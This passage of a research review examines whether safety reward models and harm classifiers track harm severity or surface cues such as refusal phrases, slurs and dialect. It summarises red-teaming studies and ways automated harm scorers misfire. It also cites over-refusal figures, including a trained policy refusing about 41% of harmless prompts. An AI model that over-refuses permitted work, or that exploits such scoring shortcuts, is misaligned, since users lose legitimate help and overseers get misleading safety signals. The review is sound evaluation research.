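| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labeled "harmful". A program that called every refusal unharmful and every other reply harmful would match 89% of these WildGuardMix labels and 93% of the GR-Train ones. The data contain almost no replies that refuse and then help anyway, such as the fraud script that opens with "I can't help with that".

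The imbalance probably comes from how developers build such datasets. They often get harmless replies from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training. Feng and colleagues found that guard models rely on refusal language when judging harm.

Another dataset, Aegis2, adds 5,200 AI-written safe replies, many of which suggest an alternative, explain the danger or steer the conversation elsewhere. These replies weaken the link between not refusing and being harmful, but they don't include harmful replies that contain a refusal, which would be the most direct counterexamples to the shortcut.

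An audit of this kind also assumes that the labels are correct. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, 27.5% of those prompts switched between safe and harmful. The annotators used a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and when they disagreed, it was typically by one step. The researchers then collapsed the scale to two labels for training, which discarded the information about degree. The relabelling covered only prompts, so it doesn't show that the labels on the replies are equally unreliable.

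### Newer preference data

Chehbouni and colleagues found that harmful preferred replies are also common outside the Anthropic data, in BeaverTails, a dataset of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs whose annotators marked replies as safe or unsafe. By those labels, 45% of the preferred replies were harmful. A classifier trained on the team's own hand labels put 19% of the harmless preferred replies in the "failed to answer" category.

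In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the safety of both replies in tens of thousands of pairs. It judged 82.2% of the chosen replies in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected replies in the Anthropic data safe. The Anthropic figure is weak evidence about harmlessness comparisons. Kumar and colleagues explain it by saying that "rejected" there means less helpful, but that is true only of the helpfulness part of the dataset. In the harmlessness part, workers judged only harm.

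Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted. That is an overstatement if the chosen reply is still the safer of the two, because the pair is then ranked correctly. They responded by keeping only pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one. This makes sense for their purpose, because DPO trains a policy model to favour the chosen reply, which should therefore be safe. For a reward model meant to grade severity, the same filter would remove every comparison between a lesser harm and a greater one. The model would then learn only to distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones.

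Preference datasets can also show how well wording alone predicts what people choose. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained models to pick the chosen reply in the Anthropic data. Their best model was right 72% of the time from the text alone. Adding a score for toxic language raised this to 78%, adding an indicator of refusal raised it to 74%, and adding both along with reply length and similarity to the prompt raised it to 83%. Refusals may matter more than this suggests, because the dataset mixes harmlessness comparisons, where a refusal probably helps a reply, with helpfulness comparisons, where it probably hurts. The result for toxic language also doesn't show whether workers objected to the wording or the harm, since an insult is both a surface cue and a mild harm.

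In one pair that Oprea and Bâra print, a user wants to play a prank on a "nerd" at school. The chosen reply suggests finding someone gullible, telling them they will win the lottery, and tricking them into handing over their wallet or phone. The rejected reply partly refuses, then suggests filling the pupil's locker with dog mess. If this is a harmlessness comparison, as the prompt suggests, the worker rated a politely worded theft as less harmful than a disgusting prank, even though the reply suggesting the prank began with a partial refusal. One could defend that choice, because the locker prank is humiliating and the theft might not work. But a reward model trained on many such choices would learn to penalize crudeness more than theft.

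*Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually analyzed split votes in two preference datasets and found that annotators often disagreed about refusals made on safety grounds, and also about which of two refusals was better. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, split votes bring the fitted scores closer together, so when a reward model scores two refusals far apart, the difference may come from something other than a shared judgment of harm.

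### Labels written by AI

Replacing workers with an AI judge makes the choices harder to audit in one respect. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) point out in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that an LLM judge returns a verdict and perhaps a rationale, but doesn't store the decisions that led to the verdict, such as whether it classified the user's message as a request for instructions. Running the judge again may give the same verdict without revealing what produced it.

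In their alternative, a language model fills in a form about each prompt and reply, including the topic, whether the user wants a method or steps, whether the reply refuses, and whether it contains substantive information. Eight written rules then turn the form into one of five verdicts. From best to worst, these are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The reply with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored form, but Lyu and Rahmani stress that this doesn't show the form was filled in correctly.

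The published rules do not account for severity. They count a substantive answer to a request for a method on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance, whether it explains how to sneak into a cinema or how to make a poison. A prompt's topic also doesn't establish whether the request is safe. If someone asks how to stop an app from sharing their location and the language model classifies the request under privacy, the rules would count a full answer as harmful and a refusal as justified, so the labels themselves would equate a sensitive topic with harm.

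Training on 465 pairs with these labels didn't increase over-refusal. The policy model refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, down from 45.2% before training. Its refusals of toxic prompts fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%.

The method records how many ranks apart two verdicts are but doesn't use the difference to weight the training loss. A pair with a helpful answer and a justified refusal therefore has the same weight as one with a helpful answer and harmful compliance. Missing labels could also be a problem for severity, because a prompt yields no preference labels if the language model fails to produce a usable form for it. This happened for eight prompts in a test set of 200, all of them self-harm prompts marked as harmful.

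## Whether scores track independent ratings of harm

The most direct test of what a harmlessness score measures is to compare it with people's ratings of how harmful the same responses are. Few studies do this, and the earliest large one asked people about something slightly different from harm.

### Anthropic's red-teaming experiment

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's early assistants in 38,961 conversations. After each one, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant "say something bad". The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4.

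The team then scored every reply with a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and kept the lowest score in each conversation. Using the average instead made little difference. Conversations that workers rated as more successful attacks tended to have lower scores, but scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating. The paper plots the relation with error bars but gives no correlation coefficient.

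The ratings and the scores weren't fully independent either. The workers who rated the conversations had also picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the reward model learned from those choices in nearly half of the conversations, those with one of the assistants. This overlap probably makes the scores match the ratings more closely than they would with new raters and new conversations.

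The two measures also disagreed about which assistants were safer. Among assistants trained by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, the larger ones scored clearly better, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Perhaps the larger assistants had learned to write replies that scored well without becoming much harder to attack. The ratings may also have been too noisy to reveal a real improvement.

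Workers' ratings of their own success are a poor measure of how harmful the responses were. A worker who wants a rude joke about a politician and gets one can honestly report a 4, while a worker who wants bomb instructions and gets half of them might report a 2. Workers may also misjudge the responses. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers had the expertise to evaluate instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine.

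The team asked crowdworkers how harmful the replies were and how easy it would be to act on them. According to a footnote, the answers showed no clear signal, so the team left them out of the paper. Crowdworkers may be unable to rate severity consistently, or the questions may have been badly worded.

### How disagreement between raters limits the test

Three other people rated the success of 1,000 of these attacks. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original worker on the full 0-to-4 scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. The 0.32 somewhat understates their agreement, because kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as heavily as one between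 0 and 4.

Weak agreement limits how well any score can match the ratings. If each rating is the true value plus random error, even a perfect score will correlate with one person's ratings at only

highest possible correlation = √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. Treating the kappas as rough estimates of reliability gives a ceiling of 0.57 on the full scale and 0.70 on the two-valued one. A reward model whose scores correlated at 0.5 with one worker's ratings would therefore be doing nearly as well as possible. Averaging several raters helps. With four, the ceiling on the full scale rises to about 0.81.

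Reducing the ratings to two values also raises the ceiling on agreement, but it removes the information about degree that a test of severity needs. A reward model that fits the line hypothesis, and so responds only to whether a reply crossed some boundary, could match two-valued ratings perfectly.

### Severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF

A team led from Peking University labelled severity directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and sorted the unsafe ones into three levels:

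| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort for a person, or a limited effect on society; legal | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to death; possibly illegal | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses | National or international resources |

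The levels are coarse. The team's examples of moderate harm include both a business getting sued for using unlicensed software and a person committing a killing. Annotators may also have found the levels hard to apply consistently. By definition, minor harm breaks no law, yet the guidelines class a plan to beat a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor, and the examples of minor harm include small-scale online extortion. The labels also aren't purely human judgments, because GPT-4 recommended labels to the annotators, who made the final decision.

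The team trained a moderation model to predict these levels. For each level, precision is the share of the model's labels that were correct, recall is the share of pairs at that level that the model labeled correctly, and F1 combines the two into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model had to identify | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pairs of any level | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
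| Minor harm | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Moderate harm | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Severe harm | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A model can evidently learn a good deal about severity from text when the labels include it, though it is much better at telling safe from unsafe. The team also reports 85% accuracy at identifying the severity of unsafe pairs. *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the paper, reports that 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are moderate, so a model could reach that accuracy by calling every unsafe pair moderate.

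The same imbalance helps explain why the model did best on moderate harm. Minor harm had the lowest F1, but rarity alone doesn't obviously explain this, because minor and severe harm are about equally rare, at 13.5% and 14% of the unsafe pairs. One likely reason is that the model can confuse minor harm with two neighbouring categories, safe and moderate, while severe harm has only one neighbour.

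The moderation model may also have learned severity partly from topic words. Language models wrote most of the questions and were instructed to write three per topic, from minor to severe. Questions about a national database and a neighbour's password differ in vocabulary as well as harm, so a moderation model could do well by associating "government" with the top level. In one example, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers describe fraudulent emails and software flaws only in general terms, and both are labelled "severe", which seems to reflect the question more than the help given.

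### Cost scores and human safety grades

Ji and colleagues also trained a cost model. Like the one in *Safe RLHF*, it learned from comparisons of which response was more harmful and from a label marking each response as harmful or harmless. Its loss did not use the three severity levels, so the model offers a test of whether comparisons and binary labels are enough to teach a model to grade severity.

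The team asked annotators to grade the safety of question-and-answer pairs, with lower grades meaning less safe and grades of 3 or below meaning unsafe. They then plotted the model's costs against these grades. They describe the costs as "well-calibrated" with human judgment, and found that the cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe.

The paper's comparison of costs with human safety grades is the closest published match to the one we want. It suggests that average costs rise as people judge responses to be less safe, as ordinal calibration requires. But the paper gives only a curve of averages and a band of one standard deviation, with no correlation coefficient, so many individual responses could still be in the wrong order. The grades are also only ordinal, so the curve can't show whether costs are proportional to harm.

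A cost model whose scores reflected only its confidence that a response was unsafe could produce a similar curve. Detailed plans for an attack are more serious than mild rudeness and easier to recognise as harmful, so confidence and severity would rise together in most samples. A test to separate the two would need serious harms that are hard to recognise, such as polite advice to mix two cleaning products, and minor harms that everyone recognises.

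Published correlations between harmlessness scores and graded severity are hard to find, except in work on how people and models rank single concepts and on reward models trained specifically to rank violations. Suitable labels do exist. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a study of reward models, uses harm labels from 0 to 3 and defines the top three levels the same way as PKU-SafeRLHF.

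### Separating harm from wording with a regression

Even a strong correlation between scores and severity wouldn't rule out that the model reacts to surface cues, because worse responses often contain more of them. A regression that includes both harm and wording can estimate the effect of each. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, fitted such a regression to the reward in their training experiments, but that reward was a prediction of user satisfaction, not harmlessness.

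In one study, researchers trained 11 language models on conversations with simulated users. Some users wanted encouragement to do something unwise, such as an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of taking up smoking to stay thin. An LLM judge played the user and predicted how satisfied they would be with each reply, and this prediction was the reward. A second LLM judge scored how harmful the reply was, for example by how strongly it encouraged the user.

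The regression covered 15,636 replies to users of this kind and had the form

reward = b₀ + b₁ × harm + b₂ × caution phrases + b₃ × refusal phrases + …

with further terms for referrals to professionals, questions, opening tone, contrast words such as "however", formatting and length. The researchers standardised all the variables. Each coefficient therefore gives the change in reward, in standard deviations, when one variable rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

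The researchers ran the analysis separately in three settings. In Action Advice, users were considering a harmful act for the first time. In Therapy Talk, users had an ongoing problem such as substance abuse. In Political QA, users wanted the model to share their politics, and "harm" meant telling them what they wanted to hear. The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values, but its text gives their direction and order.

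| | Action Advice | Therapy Talk | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in reward explained by harm alone | 29.1% | 5.4% | 65.2% |
| Variance explained by harm and wording | 47.7% | 24.1% | 69.8% |
| Harm score | Raises reward; largest effect | Raises reward; second-largest effect | Raises reward; by far the largest effect |
| Caution phrases | Lower reward; largest wording effect | Lower reward; larger effect than harm | Lower reward |
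| Referral to a professional | Lowers reward | Lowers reward | Raises reward slightly |
| Contrast words | Lower reward | Lower reward | Raise reward; largest wording effect |

The harm coefficient is positive because these users wanted harmful encouragement. A harmlessness reward model should show the opposite sign, so the numbers don't show how such a model weighs harm. But the same regression would estimate the relative weight of severity, swearing and refusal phrases if it used a harmlessness score in place of satisfaction and graded severity in place of the harm score.

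In the regression, harm explains only 5.4% of the variance in Therapy Talk, but Eshuijs and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the reward was insensitive to harm. The replies in that setting were less harmful overall, so harm may have varied too little to explain much. A harmlessness reward model tested only on mild replies could look insensitive to severity for the same reason.

The researchers also chose the wording features after looking at the replies whose reward differed most from what the harm score would predict, then tested those features on replies from the same experiments. This probably makes wording look somewhat more important than it would in new data.

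Errors in the harm ratings are a more serious problem, because they can make a surface cue appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on harm, crude language correlates with harm at 0.6, and the harm ratings have a reliability of 0.5. A regression would give the ratings a weight of 0.55 but would still give crudeness a weight of 0.37, because crudeness carries information about harm that the noisy ratings missed. With agreement as weak as in the red-teaming data, a regression could therefore make a reward model that grades severity well appear to rely on surface cues.

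### Better yardsticks

*SciHazard* offers a way to get more reliable ratings by having people rate two aspects of an answer separately. Its formula combines these ratings with the question's hazard. To check the formula, three doctoral students with relevant expertise rated each of 173 responses to dangerous scientific questions, spending an average of about an hour and a half on each. Their agreement on a single overall harm rating was 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 1 is perfect. They agreed more on how executable the answer was (0.811) and how much new risk it added (0.768).

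The combined score reached 0.832. Part of that last gain may come from the formula, which uses one fixed hazard level for each question and so gives all three raters' scores a shared component. The two separate ratings have no such component, yet both were clearly more consistent than the overall one, so asking narrower questions seems to help experts agree.

Rating responses this way is slow, so the team built an automated version that checks an answer against a list of necessary steps and searches for what is already public. They tested it by altering responses to 200 harmful questions. Changing temperatures, concentrations and other values so that a procedure would no longer work lowered the automated score by 27%, while ratings from LLM judges that gave one overall score barely changed. Adding safety warnings without changing the harmful content lowered the automated score by only 4%,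 but it lowered the score from StrongReject, an older method, by 54%. A reward model that wrongly treats disclaimers as reducing harm could therefore appear accurate when compared with StrongReject.

The formula's scores still aren't proportional to harm. It treats the five hazard levels as equal steps, so the gravest question counts only five times as much as the mildest. The level comes from a grid of legal controls and the questioner's apparent intent, without a direct count of likely victims. A question about turning an unregulated substance into a weapon gets at most 3 out of 5, however many people the weapon could kill. The scores are better for checking the order of harms than the distances between them.

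Another benchmark, *MME-Safety* (2026), helps separate the effect of severity from that of wording. It contains requests that combine images and text, with several versions of each that disguise the same harmful purpose to different degrees. GPT-4o rated the severity of each purpose from 0 to 10 using openly worded versions, and the disguised versions were given the same rating. If a system reacts differently to two versions of a request, the disguise is the likely reason, because their severity ratings are the same. But the shared ratings are valid only if the purpose stays constant across versions, and they apply to requests, not responses.

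To use either benchmark with a reward model, we would also have to deal with the arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves in the scores for each prompt. One solution is to score a harmless reply y₀ to each prompt x and measure how far the harmful reply y falls below it:

drop = s(x, y₀) − s(x, y)

The constant appears in both scores, so it cancels when the harmful reply's score is subtracted from the harmless reply's. If the reward model grades severity, this drop in score should be larger for harmful replies with higher *SciHazard* scores, and should stay about the same when only the disguise changes. The harmless reply shouldn't contain a stock refusal, because the drop would then include any bonus that the reward model gives for refusal phrases.

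## Which words and internal features move the score

Comparing scores with harm ratings can show whether a reward model tracks severity, but not which parts of a response move the score. To identify those parts, researchers have changed the wording of responses and measured the effect, and have examined reward models' internal calculations. Most of the models they tested are general-purpose, not trained for harmlessness alone.

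### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues used every token in each reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a piece of text that a model handles as a unit, such as a word, part of a word or a fragment of computer code. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Nine of the ten reward models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

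That smallest model is the one that scored "massacres" the same as a common obscenity. Its scores for other answers near the bottom were almost as close:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "love" (for comparison) | 4.344 |
| "pathologist", "blacks" | −9.250 |
| "massacres", "killers", an obscenity | −9.312 |
| "ransomware" | −9.375 |
| "murderers", a slur for gay men | −9.500 |
| "raping", a dated term for Black people | −9.625 |

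This order makes no sense as a ranking of harms. "Ransomware" (software that locks people's files until they pay) scores below "massacres", and a slur ties with "murderers". But the differences are tiny compared with the 14 points between the best and worst answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even the gap between "pathologist" and "raping" corresponds to a predicted chance of only 59% that raters would choose "pathologist". The scores come in steps of about 0.06, probably because the model ran at low numerical precision, so exact ties may be due to rounding.

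Other models gave their lowest scores to different kinds of answers. A model with 3 billion parameters from the same developer gave its lowest score, −11.43, to a fragment of computer code. "Homosexuals" came next at −11.31, below "raping" at −10.68. The model URM gave its lowest scores to swear words and sexual insults, which scored below "raping" and "fascism". Another model scored "cigarettes" and "Venezuela" below "racism" and "Taliban".

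### A bad answer or a harmful one

The word "massacres" names a harm without causing one, so its low score may only reflect a poor fit with the question. Christian and colleagues also asked the models about the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. If poor fit explains the low score, words for atrocities should score much higher as answers to the "worst" question.

For the smallest model, "murder", "slavery" and "cruelty" were among the twenty words whose scores rose most when the question changed from "best" to "worst". "Genocide" was in the top twenty for six of the ten models. Most of the apparent insensitivity to severity in the table is therefore better explained by the "best" question, to which all these words are wrong answers.

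Slurs, obscenities and names of groups, by contrast, tend to score badly on both questions. When Christian and colleagues added each word's "best" and "worst" scores together, URM's lowest totals were mostly for swear words, and the smallest model's included "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians". A harmlessness reward model should give "Jews" a low score as the worst thing ever, because that answer is hateful, but as the greatest thing ever it is at most an odd answer. Yet the lowest-scoring two-token answer the team found for the smallest model on the "greatest thing" question was the name of a software package followed by "Jews". Here the score seems to respond to the word itself, probably because names of groups often appear in harmful or rejected training examples.

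Longer answers confirm that text doesn't have to be harmful to get the lowest scores. The team used the search to build answers of about twenty tokens to "What is the best thing ever?", and the lowest-scoring ones, at around −16 to −17, were strings of meaningless code.

### Poor resolution among bad answers

For all ten models, most answers scored low and close together, while a few scored much higher. Christian and colleagues used a list of words that experts had rated for emotional tone, from −5 to 5, to measure how much the scores changed with tone among positive words and among negative words. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, a one-point difference in tone changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it was about the worst thing ever, the change was larger among negative words on average, but in only five of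 the models individually.

The researchers suggest that asking raters which response is better, instead of which is worse, may be why reward models distinguish poorly between harmful responses. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it changed the user's question and not the raters' instructions. The suggestion also fits Anthropic's harmlessness data poorly, since the workers who labeled that data marked the more harmful reply.

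Christian and colleagues compared reward model rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. By January 2025, 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. The team used each reward model to score every item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

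| Items compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.29 | About 65% |
| The 100 that people ranked highest | 0.19 | About 60% |
| The 100 that people ranked lowest | 0.08 | About 54% |

Among the items that people ranked lowest, the models matched the human order barely better than chance. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models, including some with excellent RewardBench results, ranked it substantially higher. This is closer to a failure of ordinal calibration than any result from the one-word lists, because the human ranking of the same items provides an independent standard.

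The comparison is still loose. Visitors could choose by importance as well as goodness, and they ranked the universe first and gravity seventh, while the models favoured "unconditional love" and "imagination". Some items appeared in only six comparisons, so parts of the human ranking are noisy. The visitors also weren't a representative sample. But these problems don't easily explain the gap for "Black people", which ranked around 200th among the visitors and averaged 6,591st across the models' rankings.

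### Common words and inherited preferences

A word's frequency in English also affects its score. More common words scored higher in all ten models on the "best" question, in eight on "greatest" and in seven on "worst". Positive words tend to be more common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis holding emotional tone constant. The effect then appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". If this carries over to full responses, harmful advice in everyday words may score slightly higher than the same advice in technical terms.

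Frequency effects suggest that pretraining still influences reward scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using the same ten reward models, 54 questions and standard lists of words about values. When the questions asked for something like the greatest thing ever, models built on Llama ranked words such as "success" and "skills" higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words such as "love" and "friends" higher. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. The original language models showed the same difference, and it persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data.

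Pretraining evidently gives reward models preferences that no rater expressed, as well as knowledge about harm. Two developers could therefore train on the same harmlessness comparisons and get models that weigh a betrayal of friends and a loss of freedom differently. Some of the inherited differences may not reflect values. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, as if the words themselves raised the score.

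### The same meaning in another dialect

Testing single words can't show how the score changes when wording changes but meaning doesn't. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate this effect by translating 1,843 RewardBench examples into African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Rules that change grammar and spelling turned "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

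All 17 reward models tested became less accurate at picking the response that the benchmark marks as better when the text was translated into African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 models. In two examples, translation reversed a model's ranking of the replies without changing the harm. One model scored a refusal above a reply that supplied the PIN, "1234", in the original version of the PIN example, but preferred the reply with the PIN in the translated version. Another scored a sympathetic answer about having a sick dog put down above a refusal, but preferred the refusal after translation.

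The models also scored the mainstream version of a response above its translation into African American Language, with effect sizes ranging from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Part of this gap may be a penalty for awkward translation rather than for the dialect, since students who speak African American Language rated texts produced by the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs with texts written by people, mostly on Twitter, six models favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. This test also has weaknesses, because the texts came without prompts and looked unlike a chatbot's replies. The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect is therefore uncertain, but there is better evidence that changes in wording can reverse their judgments.

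The evidence on profanity is less direct. URM gave its lowest scores to isolated swear words, and Oprea and Bâra found that a score for toxic language helps predict which reply people chose. Neither study measured how much adding a swear word to an otherwise unchanged reply lowers its score.

### Explaining a slur without endorsing it

A harmless reply can also contain offensive content. Suppose a user asks why people object to a joke that says dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. A good explanation has to name the stereotype behind the joke, which is that members of some racial groups are unemployed. If the score tracked severity, mentioning that stereotype in the explanation wouldn't lower it.

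In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four language models write such explanations for 30,899 social media posts, each in three versions. For the first version, the language model received only the post. For the second, it also received people's judgment of whether the post was offensive. For the third, it received the group the post targeted and the stereotype it relied on. Two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, both among the ten that Christian and colleagues tested, then scored the explanations.

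| Scorer | How often the third version beat the second |
|---|---|
| People, on offensive posts | 59% |
| ArmoRM | 28% |
| URM | 23% |
| Four LLM judges, on average | 11% |

People slightly favoured the explanations that drew on the stereotype, while the reward models usually scored them lower. The human rate is only a rough estimate, because it comes from a sample of 200 items and the researchers discarded many of the ratings for poor quality, but it is more than twice the rate for either reward model.

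Offensive wording is the most likely cause of the score differences. Explanations scored higher when an automatic measure rated them as less offensive, with correlations of up to 0.45 for ArmoRM and 0.37 for URM, and lower when their tone was more negative. Other differences between the versions, such as their complexity, could also affect the scores. Vecchi and colleagues also report that sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average, but this percentage is hard to interpret because most reward scores have no natural zero.

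ArmoRM calculates separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety before combining them. The researchers trained a small additional network to weight these scores differently, after which the third version scored higher than the second 79% of the time. ArmoRM's component scores must therefore contain much of the information needed to tell the explanations apart. However, the researchers trained the network on the assumption that the third version was always better for offensive posts. The new model favours that version more often than people do, so it may now reward mentions of stereotypes instead of penalising them.

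### Keyword errors in other harm evaluators

Tools that researchers use to detect harmful responses make similar mistakes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical responses from two Llama chat models under attack to eight such tools: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and four sets of instructions for an LLM judge. None is a reward model, so the results show how automated harm scoring can fail, but not how often reward models fail this way.

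One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses and judged 48 of them harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 that the researcher had judged harmless. On the newer Llama model, it flagged 34 harmless responses, 32 of which contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons. The tool takes only the response as input, and a refusal to explain how to build a bomb may still mention a bomb. The tool and the safety model Llama Guard 3 also both flagged an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Reward models take the request as input too, which should make it easier to recognise a refusal or a joke.

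A ninth tool, which detects toxic language, made the opposite error. It flagged only 3 of the 1,040 responses, none of them among the 48 harmful ones. Wan and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because most of the harmful responses gave instructions without toxic wording. An LLM judge with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict came closest to the researcher's labels, with a kappa of 0.81, against 0.21 for the moderation tool. Only one person labelled the responses, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's own idea of harm.

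### Looking inside a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined the internal calculations of two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, whereas tests on wording treat the model as a black box. The researchers trained both models on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets, so both are harmlessness reward models.

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In the smaller model, each list has 2,048 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because the network can use it for several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each list from a few patterns, or features, drawn from a much larger set:

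z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the original list of activations, and z gives the strength of each of 16,384 features. TopK keeps the 64 strongest and sets the rest to zero. V turns these strengths back into a list, x̂, and training adjusts W, V and b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only 64 features can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as insulting language.

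Shi and colleagues then looked for features that differed between chosen and rejected responses. They gave each feature the score

(h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is its total strength across the chosen responses, h⁻ is its total across the rejected ones, and C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest differences from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

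There are separate features for insults, cybercrime and refusals to give illegal guidance, among others. This separation makes it possible to grade severity, since a model that represented insults and cybercrime in the same way could hardly score them differently for the right reasons. But it doesn't show how much each feature affects the score.

The label on a feature can also mislead, because some features labelled as detecting harm seem to respond to the topic of harm as much as to harm itself. One that GPT-4o described as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content was more active in the chosen responses, which are supposed to be the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of such content, including a refusal. Another, labelled "harmful or unsafe content", was more active in rejected responses, but people described it as responding to text about avoiding violence and showing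 respect. In one example, the rejected response refused to give tips for a stabbing move in a video game.

Shi and colleagues used the filter to remove patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. A feature for length or formatting could therefore influence the reward without appearing among the 32, so we can't conclude from the list that the reward ignores such cues. The filter also doesn't separate severity from wording. Its instructions were to rate how relevant a feature was to safety, rather than how severe a harm it represented, and both unsafe content and refusals were given as examples of the top rating.

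In a small causal test, the team multiplied the strength of one feature by five. GPT-4o had described the feature as covering refusals and the discouragement of violence, hate speech and misinformation. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat comparisons. The feature can therefore affect the score, but its description includes both refusals and other ways of opposing harm, so the test doesn't show which of these caused the increase.

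PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the two datasets behind these reward models, already has severity labels, which would allow a more informative test. Researchers could compare answers about cybercrime at each severity level and check whether the cybercrime feature grows stronger as the damage increases, and whether strengthening it lowers the score. If the feature were equally strong for a guessed password and an attack on a hospital, it would be detecting the topic rather than the severity of the harm.

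## Benchmark tests that separate harm from refusal phrasing

Safety benchmarks for reward models mostly consist of pairs of responses in which one refuses a request and the other complies. The refusal should score higher if the request is harmful, and the compliant response should score higher if the request only sounds harmful. The benchmarks report accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the right response scores higher.

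### A model that always prefers refusals

A reward model that always scores refusals above answers would be 100% accurate on harmful requests and 0% accurate on harmless ones. A model that always prefers answers would get the reverse. Each model would get a perfect score on one part of the test, even though its scores don't depend on harm.

The two accuracies have to be read together. Let r be the accuracy on requests that call for a refusal and a the accuracy on requests that call for an answer. The model then prefers the refusal for a share r of the harmful requests and a share 1 − a of the harmless ones. The difference between these shares is

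D = r − (1 − a) = r + a − 1

D is 0 for both of the models above and for one that guesses. It is 1 for a model that is always right.

A model that scores only harmlessness needs a different target accuracy. Explaining how to kill an enemy in a video game is harmless, and so is refusing to explain it. A perfect grader of harm would score the two responses equally, so it would pick the explanation about half the time. Its accuracy would be close to 100% on harmful requests but only about 50% on harmless ones, because doing better requires a score that also rewards helpfulness.

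### RewardBench

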